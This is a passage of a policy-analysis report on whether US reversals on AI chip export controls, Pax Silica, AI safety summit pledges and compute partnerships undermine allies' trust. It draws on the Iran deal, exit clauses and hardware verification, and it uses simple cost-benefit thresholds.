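Until 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would deny licences for H200-class chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips already on sale in the United States. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance, a measure of computing speed, below 21,000, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra. The seller must show that the buyer screens its own customers and that an independent US laboratory has tested the chips. Kozlowskyj adds that sales to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States.

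A press release from BIS (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, as arguing that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Supporters of the policy think Chinese companies will have less reason to develop their own chips if they can buy American ones. By this argument, the sales complement the Dutch and Japanese controls, which make it harder for China to produce advanced chips at all. Critics reply that China gets the computing power either way. If they are right, the benefit B for which the Dutch and Japanese agreed to restrict equipment sales has shrunk, even though Washington did not reopen sales of that equipment.

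The rule also limits the more favourable review to chips exported from the United States, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Applications to ship the same chips to China from another country still face a presumption of denial, so a distributor in Singapore that wants to resell H200s to a Chinese buyer can expect a refusal.

Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security described the policy as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." He is quoted in *Pax Silica*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), an American think tank. His remark is fair about chips, but on equipment Washington kept its own firms under the rules it wanted others to follow. American interests explain the difference. Nvidia has no close foreign rival in advanced AI chips, so it has no reason to want partners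 bound by controls, and it wants the Chinese market open. American toolmakers have foreign rivals, so if controls must exist, they want them to apply to everyone. A partner estimating r for equipment should give more weight to the toolmakers' interest than to what happened to the H20.

Kozlowskyj argues that China's restrictions on minerals also pushed Washington towards softer chip controls. Retaliation against the leader thus lowers r for every partner, and retaliation against a partner raises C. Yet China did not welcome the concessions. CEPA reported that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, alleging that the chips had hidden features that could shut them down, and that Nvidia had reportedly suspended H20 production. In early 2026, according to Kozlowskyj, Chinese customs authorities were under instructions to block H200 imports, although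 Chinese firms had ordered more than two million of the chips.

The later rules tightened controls again, and much of the burden fell outside America. In May 2025 Washington had stopped enforcing the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. According to Quartz (2026), this created doubt about whether Chinese firms could buy advanced chips through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia. Guidance from BIS (2026) settled the question by tracing the licence requirement to an older rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates the requirement to November 2023 and notes that it applies wherever the Chinese-owned firm is located.

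Chinese companies could still rent computing power. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, published by the data-centre services company Introl, reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill against the practice. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access", published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Data-centre operators in third countries now have to give up Chinese customers in the same year that Washington began to allow Nvidia to sell H200s directly to China.

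### What the partners did

Commentators expected these reversals to weaken the coalition. Kozlowskyj warned in February 2026 that the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea might reconsider their restrictions if American commitments looked negotiable under industry pressure. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) called American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and argued that it made planning harder for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. These forecasts are reasonable, but the actions of governments and companies give them less support.

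South Korea is the clearest test, because Washington broke an assurance it had given Korean firms. Samsung and SK hynix make a large share of their memory chips in China with American tools. In October 2023 the United States gave them open-ended permission to keep supplying those factories, but in August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the permission at the end of the year. Introl reports that the companies now have to apply for annual licences. The South Korean government pressed Washington for workable terms, and in December 2025 it became a founding signatory of Pax Silica. It had a great deal to lose by refusing, because the companies' factories in China need American parts every year.

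Taiwan tightened its own export controls in June 2025, after Washington had blocked H20 sales to China and before it reversed that decision. It added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to the list of organisations that need special permission to receive strategic goods. TSMC had already stopped making some advanced AI chips for Chinese customers in late 2024, on American instructions. Taiwan depends so heavily on the United States for its security that its conduct is weak evidence of how other states would act.

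The Dutch fared worst. In late September 2025 Washington extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist, including Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars whose Chinese parent was on the list. The next day the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia. Ministers said they feared its technology would leave Europe, and denied acting at American request. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and CEPA warned that car factories around the world could close.

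Washington and Beijing reached a truce at the end of October, and the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year. The Dutch government suspended its own order on 19 November, citing constructive talks with China. Washington had not promised to protect the Netherlands, so this was not abandonment in the strict sense. But the Dutch had faced retaliation in a dispute between two larger powers, which then settled their part of it separately. Dutch officials may have learned from this that C could be far higher than the value of ASML's lost orders.

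Even so, the Netherlands signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), which cited the *Financial Times*. Japan signed the declaration's successor, the San Francisco Declaration, in November, ten months after the H200 rule. Under current-interest theory, partners might have started relaxing their controls in the summer of 2025, as soon as Nvidia's lobbying seemed likely to succeed. The documented moves show neither this early relaxation nor the later withdrawal that reputation theory would predict.

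Neither theory fails this test outright, because refusing still carried a penalty and the declarations demanded little. Any damage would probably be hard to see. Ministries seldom publish decisions on individual licences, and a government that had lost confidence could approve more borderline sales, take longer over the next American request or allow more maintenance of equipment already in China without announcing a change of policy.

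### Uneven costs

Sojun Park, a political scientist at MIT, attributes the strain mainly to how the costs of the controls are distributed. He argues that companies in the allied countries Washington needs have deep ties to Chinese customers and lose more from the controls than many American firms do. Keeping these allies on board, in his view, takes long and patient diplomacy, and he wants Washington to acknowledge and offset their costs. He treats uncertainty about American policy as a secondary problem, writing that disagreements within the Trump administration over the H20 cast doubt on its determination and make an already difficult task harder.

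A payment T to the partner lowers the threshold for joining to (C − T)/B, just as a penalty of the same size would. A payment of 2 would lower it from 60 per cent to 40 per cent. Over time, though, the effects differ. A partner that joins to avoid a penalty is worse off than if the coalition had never existed, and its companies have a reason to replace American components so that the penalty no longer applies. A payment creates no such reason. In a related recommendation for Pax Silica, ORF America calls for American spending and commitments "rather than just one-way supplication".

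The costs do appear uneven in the way Park describes. While export controls tightened, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers earned a share of their revenue in China that must have been uncomfortably large for their governments. American policy has also offered these allies little to make up for the costs. Pax Silica signatories can get help with buying American AI products, but the Atlantic Council finds that foreign companies appear ineligible to take part in the American programme that packages such products for export. An ally's companies may therefore lose Chinese customers without gaining a share of the sales that Washington promotes elsewhere.

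Either cost or distrust can keep a partner out of a coalition, so a reluctant partner's demands are better evidence of its motive than whether it joins. A partner that objects to the cost should be satisfied with money, exemptions or time to adjust. One that distrusts the leader should want a commitment that binds the leader, such as a clause releasing everyone from a restriction as soon as American firms resume the same sales. The allies mainly wanted to trade in the 1957 and 1982 disputes, while some Europeans wanted limits on Washington in the argument over the San Francisco Declaration.

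### Pax Silica from its launch to San Francisco

Pax Silica has added members quickly. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) both list seven countries that signed the declaration at its launch in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Atlantic Council's figure of eleven is too high for the signing itself. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. India joined in February on the sidelines of an AI summit in New Delhi, where Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, spoke against "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026).

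Digital Policy Alert records ten more signatories at the second summit in late June, some of whom signed soon after Washington cut access to American AI models. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. The separate June statement on AI growth and access had 35. At the launch, CEPA had pointed out that Taiwan and the Netherlands attended only as guests and that Germany was missing, which it took as a sign that Washington valued political alignment above technical importance. Germany and the Netherlands signed in June.

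The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the coalition's founding text, commits its signatories to very little. They "affirm", "recognize", "encourage" and "seek", but they do not undertake to restrict any product. They agree that cooperation on enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology is important, which leaves each government to decide its own policies. The closest the text comes to an American obligation is a statement that the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The United States holds most of that technology, so this is mainly an American promise, and the word "endeavor" makes it weak.

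Money has not made up for the vague wording. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put 250 million dollars of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. It also found that a planned cargo-checking system, starting in Panama at a cost of up to 50 million dollars, was publicly listed with total funding of zero. Even the full 250 million dollars would equal only about 4 per cent of ASML's 2023 sales to China, and it would be spread over a much larger group.

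The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 went somewhat further. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the ten signatories agreed on a common way of identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure to protect. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, know-how and production inputs whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms. The declaration also calls for stronger enforcement of national policies and proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

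The AI supply-chain security declaration signed by the United States and nine other countries sets no new tariffs or trade bans and creates no treaty-like obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). It also contains no common control list and no shared limits on exports to China, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Its members have committed to little compared with members of older arrangements.

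| Arrangement | Members | What they agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–94 | Most NATO countries, Japan and later Australia | Refuse to sell goods on common lists unless the other members allowed an exception |
| Matching equipment controls, 2023 | United States, Japan, Netherlands | Require licences for similar machines, each under its own law |
| Pax Silica Declaration, 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Cooperate on supply chains in general terms |
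| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | 10 at signing | Use shared definitions and propose working groups |

Only the first two arrangements made companies give up sales. The strictest current controls on chipmaking equipment are based on an understanding among three governments that predates Pax Silica, a larger group that has not added to those controls.

The countries that joined in June were also not the ones that deepened their commitments by signing in San Francisco. The ten governments that signed there were the seven founders plus Qatar, the Emirates and India, all of which had joined by February. Some countries may have been absent because the event was a "Founders Retreat", and 凤凰网 reported that the *Financial Times* expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within the week. The Commission could not have signed that day because it did not yet have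 permission. Member states had authorised it to negotiate only on 11 November.

Besides timing, European objections concerned vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and risks to the EU's freedom to make its own rules, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). 凤凰网 reports that some member states wanted objective criteria for "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" because they feared Washington could use loose terms to press them into new restrictions. They were also worried because earlier American chip limits, which the Trump administration withdrew in 2025, had treated some EU countries worse than others. A footnote in the final text says that for some participants "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term, simply means artificial intelligence.

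The EU's request for tighter definitions looks like a sign of distrust, because it is one of the safeguards that Mattes looked for and ASML gives the EU some power to insist on it. But the EU already defines AI in its own law and would want consistent wording from even the most dependable partner. The fear of American discretion is harder to explain by a wish for consistency. The evidence from San Francisco suggests that distrust of Washington has delayed Europe's agreement to a modest text and made Europeans ask for more precise terms, but has not stopped them from joining the initiative.

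Beijing treated the declaration as hostile. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and warned that their own companies would lose markets if they excluded China. China's foreign ministry also objected to closed groups. This response was only verbal, whereas Nexperia's customers had lost supplies a year earlier. If the working groups ever produce a common control list, the signatories can expect more than criticism, and whether they think Washington would stand by them will matter much more than it did in November 2026.

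## AI safety pledges

AI safety pledges lack the penalties that help hold export-control coalitions together. Washington can punish a foreign company that sells restricted machines, and a toolmaking country can resume its sales if the others cheat. But if a government signs a statement on safe AI and then ignores it, no court hears the case and nobody loses a licence. The other signatories can rely on little besides their expectations of how it will behave, so a record of abandoning partners should matter more for safety pledges than elsewhere in AI governance.

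The opposing view is that the pledges have required so little that no partner ever relied on them. Under the condition for joining a coalition, each view can be right about a different kind of pledge. With no penalty, a partner should carry out its side if r, the chance that the leader carries out its own, exceeds C/B, or C/10 if B is again 10.

| What the pledge asks of the partner | C | Threshold for r |
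|---|---|---|
| Sign a statement of principles | 0 | 0% |
| Share testing methods with other governments | 1 | 10% |
| Hold back its own developers' strongest models until they pass safety tests | 7 | 70% |

In the earlier example, a leader that had never abandoned a partner had a 79 per cent chance of passing two serious tests in a row, and a leader that had done so once had a 54 per cent chance. Only the last threshold falls between those figures. Sharing methods might bring a smaller benefit, but even with a B of 2 its threshold would be 50 per cent, which is below both figures. A bad record therefore threatens only pledges that require a large sacrifice, such as holding back a state's own developers, and no government has yet made that promise to the others.

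### The summits and their texts

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The signatories of its declaration accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the risks together. Later texts focused less on these risks.

| Date | Text | Signatories | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Identify the risks of the most capable models and keep meeting |
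| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 10 countries and the EU | Cooperate on safety science through public institutes |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, also in Seoul | 16 companies | Publish safety frameworks and hold back models with intolerable risks |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60, including China and India but not the United States or Britain | Make AI open, ethical and widely available |
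| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 89 countries and the EU | Voluntary principles on access, growth and trust |
| June 2026 | Declaration on AI Opportunity | 35 countries and regions | Promote innovation, investment and light regulation |

The companies' commitments in Seoul came closest to a promise of restraint. The developers agreed to define in advance which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit. Several missed the deadline and faced no penalty. Because companies, not governments, made these promises, other governments could learn little from the missed deadline about whether Washington would keep its word.

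In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. British officials complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and neglected the harder questions of national security.

A year later the United States did sign in New Delhi, at the fourth summit in the series and the first in the global South (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). MeriTalk lists Britain, China, Iran and Russia among the other signatories. Every member of the G7 signed too (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, 2026). The principles are voluntary (CADE, *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, 2026), so the American delegation could sign and still use the same summit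 to reject global governance of AI in favour of "real AI sovereignty" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

A week after the New Delhi summit closed, the United States was at war with Iran, though both had signed the summit's text. None of the signatories could have joined out of trust in all the others. This is the best piece of evidence for the view that such pledges never rested on trust.

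The June 2026 Pax Silica summit produced the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026) calls the Declaration on AI Opportunity. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories "support", "plan", "seek" and "endeavor". The text does not use the words "safety" or "risk" and has no terms for penalties or for leaving. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg as saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". A signatory that later adopted strict safety rules would be departing from the joint statement, which is therefore in tension with the Bletchley Declaration, although a government can consistently sign both. The San Francisco Declaration of November, which Combs (2026) covers in *UAE signs San Francisco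 Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, also does not address model safety.

Other forums show the same drift. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the G7 updated the reporting framework of its Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme for developers, in May 2026, but the leaders' texts in June did not mention it. They also report that 29 countries signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

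### The safety institutes

The AI safety institutes are the only part of the summit process with staff and a work programme. Britain and the United States announced theirs at the time of the Bletchley summit. According to the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), bodies from nine countries and the European Commission launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, building on the Statement of Intent from Seoul.

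In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It still tests models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it must now also protect American companies from foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome. That role is awkward because CAISI belongs to an international network with some of the governments responsible for such regulation. Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name that February.

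The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All ten members stayed, including the United States, and Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members met in Seoul in 2026 and finished their first guidance on good practice, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the British institute, AISI. The guidance builds on an American government publication and advises outside testers on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities and making results comparable.

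Cooperation on measurement survived a change of American government that ended cooperation on much else. It requires little of each member, and each can use the methods regardless of what the others do. The institutes have not had to rely on one another for commitments that would do harm if broken, such as a promise to delay releasing a model that another member's tests had found dangerous.

American capacity may still be shrinking. In May 2026 CAISI agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, having already reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But an executive order in June made the Treasury and the security agencies the lead on early government access to models, and Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether that access would connect to CAISI's testing. Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026) reported that by November the centre had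 no head, was issuing no reports and had closer ties to the White House. A partner could lose a useful counterpart this way without Washington announcing that it had left.

### Broken promises and declined ones

Only some of these steps count as abandonment.

| American step | Effect on earlier promises |
|---|---|
| January 2025: revokes the order that made leading developers report their safety tests to the government | Ends a domestic rule that partners may have counted on |
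| February 2025: refuses the Paris statement | Declines a new promise |
| June 2025: renames its safety institute | Stays in the network but narrows the purpose it had described to partners |
| February 2026: refuses a declaration on military AI | Declines a new promise, having endorsed a similar text in 2024 |
| June 2026: launches the Declaration on AI Opportunity | Makes a new promise about something else |

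None of these actions broke an explicit commitment to another government. The revoked order and the renamed institute fit the wider sense of abandonment, since Washington had led its partners to expect an American programme on AI safety and then changed its aims. The refusals to sign do not fit it, because a government that declines pledges it does not intend to keep preserves the credibility of those it signs. Democratic leaders seem to do much the same when they limit their alliance promises to those they expect to keep. An honest refusal is therefore good evidence about present policy, but not evidence of unreliability.

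Partners had reason to react to US policy whether or not the United States had broken a pledge. Britain's government had promised a law on the most powerful AI models, but ministers put it off early in 2025, partly to stay in step with the new US administration, according to press reports at the time. Britain was following current US preferences rather than reacting to a broken US promise, and the effect on AI safety was probably larger than that of any broken pledge so far.

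The declaration on military AI offers the most direct evidence that doubts about Washington discourage pledges. About a third of the countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed it in February 2026, but the United States and China did not. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to several attendees and delegates, uncertainty about future US-European relations had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. These remarks leave the motive unclear. Some governments may have doubted American support in a war and wanted to keep their own military options open, which is close to what reputation theory predicts. Others may simply have wanted to avoid annoying Washington.

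### The Iran nuclear deal

The US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal is a much clearer case of leaving an agreement, though it does not concern AI. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent, far below weapons grade, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump withdrew the United States anyway on 8 May 2018 and restored US sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them step by step.

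The Iran deal was a political commitment that the Senate had never approved, so one president could drop what another had accepted. Every AI pledge in the table of summits has the same weakness. The Quincy Institute's *Our Afghanistan Exit Won’t Shatter U.S. Credibility* argues that quitting agreements like this one damaged American credibility more than leaving Afghanistan did, and that people now expect the United States to renege whenever a new party takes office. It is an opinion piece without data, but what Iran asked for afterwards supports the point about new governments.

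During the 2021 and 2022 talks in Vienna on reviving the Iran nuclear deal, Iranian negotiators wanted the Biden administration to guarantee that no later president would withdraw again. American officials replied that they could not legally bind a successor. Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, suggested that Congress at least issue a political statement supporting the deal. Iran also wanted time to check that sanctions relief had arrived before completing its own steps, and it sought to store its advanced centrifuges instead of destroying them, which would have let it resume enrichment quickly if Washington left.

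These demands went beyond the terms of 2015, and Iranian officials explicitly tied them to the withdrawal, which is stronger evidence than hard bargaining alone. It does not show that the American record caused the talks to fail, since there were also disputes over the IAEA's investigation of old uranium traces and the American listing of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organization.

The withdrawal deterred other governments less. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, met Trump in Singapore five weeks later, although the two never agreed on terms for disarmament. Britain, France and Germany, which had opposed the withdrawal, set up a channel in 2019 for trading with Iran without triggering American sanctions. The channel completed one transaction, in 2020, and closed in 2023. That same year, all three governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety alongside the United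 States. Either they judged American conduct on AI separately, as the theory of separate reputations by field would predict, or the declaration required so little that they had no need to consider the American record.

### Tying one's hands

A government that others do not trust can try to make breaking its promises more damaging to itself. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They define tying hands as increasing the penalties a government would face for later breaking a commitment, which it avoids by keeping its word. A leader might do this with a public vow that voters and other governments would hold against anyone who broke it, or with a law that requires Congress to have a say before the president acts.

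A government will keep a promise as long as breaking it would lose more in votes and cooperation than it would gain. In Patell and Guest's formal model, a rival decides whether to attack now or let the state that made the promise go on to gain an overwhelming advantage. Restrained and aggressive states both make the promise because it wards off the attack, so the rival cannot tell from the promise which kind of state it faces. The rival can relax only if an aggressive state would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking the promise.

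A state's gain from breaking a promise can grow after it makes the promise. If powerful AI raises that gain from 3 to 12, a penalty of 5 no longer deters the state. A new president may also want things that the old one did not. Punishment may fail both at home and abroad. American voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary, especially if breaking it seems to benefit them, and other states normally punish through later dealings, which a dominant state might no longer need.

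Spending money up front does not solve the problem. An aggressive state has more to gain from calming its rivals than a restrained one, so it will also spend the money, wait and then break its word. A deposit works better because the state loses it only if it misbehaves. Patell and Guest suggest housing many American AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

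These difficulties are smaller for ordinary pledges among allies. Skipping a promised safety test might gain a government a few months of commercial advantage, which a modest penalty could outweigh. But a public vow is a poor substitute for a good reputation because it works by putting the government's reputation at risk. A government whose partners already expect it to break its word has less to lose by breaking it again. Patell and Guest make the converse point that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more believable.

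A state with a record of abandoning partners can reassure them more with a law than with a pledge, because more people have to agree before a law changes. But laws can still change, as when the EU, which has the most detailed AI law of any major power, postponed its rules on high-risk systems by 16 months in 2026.

### Exit terms written in advance

Another approach is to set rules for how a state may leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines a hypothetical agreement among the NATO countries and China to cap the computing power used to train any model. He assumes that no signatory could shut down another's chips, which leaves reputation as the main reason to comply. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the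 agreement by two years or end it. A member could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

The notice period is based on how quickly a country outside the agreement could catch up. Finke imagines one that has acquired enough chips and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading facility so far took about four months, so members would learn of the threat in time to respond. A four-month notice period is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

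Notice helps a partner by letting it recover some of its costs. In the last section's formula, a partner that could recover 2 of its 6 after the leader failed needed r to be above 50 per cent. If a warning let it recover 4, the threshold would fall to

(6 − 4) ÷ (10 − 4) = 0.33, or 33 per cent.

A partner could then cooperate with a leader that it thought more likely than not to leave. That is a large gain from a clause that requires neither new technology nor a better reputation for the leader.

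States have used exit clauses in very different ways:

| Agreement | Exit terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years' notice after a minimum term | Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months' notice, for extraordinary events | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed it, then withdrew in 2003, which many members do not recognise |
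| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months' notice, for extraordinary events | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Paris climate agreement, 2015 | One year's notice, after three years in force | The United States left, rejoined and left again |

The United States followed the rules in the last two cases, and its partners still lost its cooperation. An exit clause makes departure orderly but can also make it easier. The usual test of "extraordinary events" is weak because the departing state judges for itself whether events qualify. Finke recommends an exit clause mainly because an outsider might develop powerful AI, and would omit the clause if there were no such outsider.

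If the cap has a fixed end date, developers who expect it to lapse can spend the last year preparing for a much larger training run. The four months are an estimate based on construction time, so a member that already had the chips and a plan to use them could turn the notice period into a head start.

The Iran deal had no withdrawal clause, but it did set out consequences for non-performance. Any participant could report serious non-performance by Iran to the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest treat this "snapback" as a model for automatic penalties, but it applied only to Iran. If Washington restored its sanctions, Iran's only remedy was to stop meeting its own limits. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, most of the Council refused to recognise the attempt because the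 United States had already left the deal. A weaker partner in an AI agreement should therefore check whether the automatic penalty also applies to the stronger one.

### Verification

States can rely on evidence instead of trust if verification exposes a breach while they can still respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a secure processor to each advanced AI chip, which could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing without revealing everything about it. Governments could use these processors to check one another's compliance and retaliate by their own means, or the chips could enforce agreed rules themselves, for example by refusing to train a model above a certain size until it had passed safety tests. Changing those rules would require signatures from all or most members, so no new president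 could cancel them alone.

Their analysis of two rivals shows why speed matters. A state that breaks the agreement restarts a race with a better chance of winning, but the race could also end in a catastrophe that ruins both sides. They conclude that an expected catastrophe risk of about 10 per cent could keep both in the agreement if winning were worth one and a half times the present balance of power and the first to defect had at most a 75 per cent chance of winning.

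A simplified calculation gives nearly the same figure. Suppose the present balance is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. With a 75 per cent chance of winning, defection is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 before counting the risk of catastrophe. An 11 per cent risk lowers that to about 1, the value of staying.

| How quickly the other side detects the breach | Defector's chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe needed to deter it |
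|---|---|---|
| Within days | 60% | None |
| After some months | 75% | 11% |
| Too late to catch up | 90% | 26% |

The detection times are illustrative, but the table shows why Aarne and Petrie think, surprisingly, that checking may be more stable than rules built into the chips. If one government breaks an agreement based on checking, the other can abandon it at once. Under built-in rules, a government that had secretly learned to bypass them could race ahead while its rival was still trying to unlock its own chips.

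The weak points are mostly physical. An intelligence service could hide a flaw in the design, or a state could stockpile ordinary chips without the processor. If inspectors randomly tested one chip in every thousand, they would have only a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 tampered chips. A government could also claim that some chips had gone missing. Patell and Guest add that a rival would need proof about the systems it knew of and proof that no secret ones existed, which might require intrusive tracking of computing power across a whole country. The hardware may also take several years to develop.

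Verification cannot show whether a state will keep a promise in the future. In 2018, inspectors could confirm that Iran was complying with the nuclear deal, but no inspection could have assured Iran that the United States would stay in it. Verification works much better for promises not to do something, such as training a model above a certain size, than for promises to keep supplying something for ten years.

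### Allies and rivals

US–Soviet arms control shows how far verification can replace goodwill. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, each side used its own satellites to monitor the other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors also visited each other's bases. Neither government needed a good opinion of the other's character. The Soviet Union could sign arms treaties with the United States in 1972, during the American withdrawal from Vietnam, since the withdrawal gave it no reason to think American missiles would be harder to count.

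A pledge between the United States and China to limit dangerous AI would work in the same way. Beijing would ask what it could check and how fast it could respond, and American treatment of Afghanistan or Ukraine would be poorer evidence on these points than American treatment of past agreements. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after its view of the threat changed, and the Iran deal in 2018, after a president from a different party took office. Both agreements restricted strategic technology. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for protection against American withdrawal even if they fully trusted the inspections.

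Allies usually need less checking than rivals. The members of the measurement network share methods without inspecting one another's data centres, because a member that cheated would gain little. But they can still lose a partner, and chip sensors can't detect that a president is about to end a country's participation. Written notice and domestic law are therefore more useful to allies than fast verification, which is more useful to rivals.

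Notice of withdrawal is also less useful to a rival that is behind. Finke assumes that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. If Washington announced its departure from his agreement, China would have four months to prepare for a competitor whose lead was already longer than that, so Beijing would have good reason to demand a longer notice period than Washington would want to give.

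## Compute partnerships

A compute partnership depends on a promise of continued supply, which inspections cannot guarantee. The buyer must spend heavily on land, buildings and electricity before it learns whether the supplier will keep that promise.

### What the partner buys

| What the partner gets | What Washington can stop later | When the partner feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips installed in its own data centres | Spare parts, repairs and software support | Over months or years |
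| Chips on order | Delivery, by refusing or revoking a licence | At the next shipment |
| Buildings, power and cooling | Nothing directly, but they earn little without chips | When the next shipment fails to arrive |
| Computing rented from an American cloud company | The service | The same day |
| Access to American AI models | The service, as it did in June 2026 | The same day |

If Washington ended a partnership overnight, a country with its own chips would still have working machines, while one that rented computing power in Virginia would lose access to it. The installed chips would fall behind newer ones. If new chips do twice as much work per unit of electricity every two years, three-year-old chips do only about 35 per cent as much as new ones on the same power supply.

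A partner may not control the chips on its own territory. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said American cloud companies would own and operate most of the computing power planned for the United Arab Emirates, according to CEPA. An Emirati ministry using those machines in Abu Dhabi would rent them from an operator that has to obey American orders.

American law also applies to chips after delivery. One provision, General Prohibition 10, bars people from dealing in a controlled item once they know, or should know, that someone has broken the export rules with it. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) points out that this exposes service providers as well as users to penalties. If Washington decided that a buyer had broken its licence terms, foreign engineers might refuse to repair the buyer's chips.

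### The hold-up problem

Suppose a government can build a data centre for 30, fill it with American chips for 50 and earn 100 from it, for a gain of 20. Without chips the buildings would be worth 5. Before building, the government would reject any chip price above 70. Once it has spent the 30, it would pay up to 95 to avoid leaving the buildings empty. At that price it would lose 25 overall, the same as if the supplier cut it off completely.

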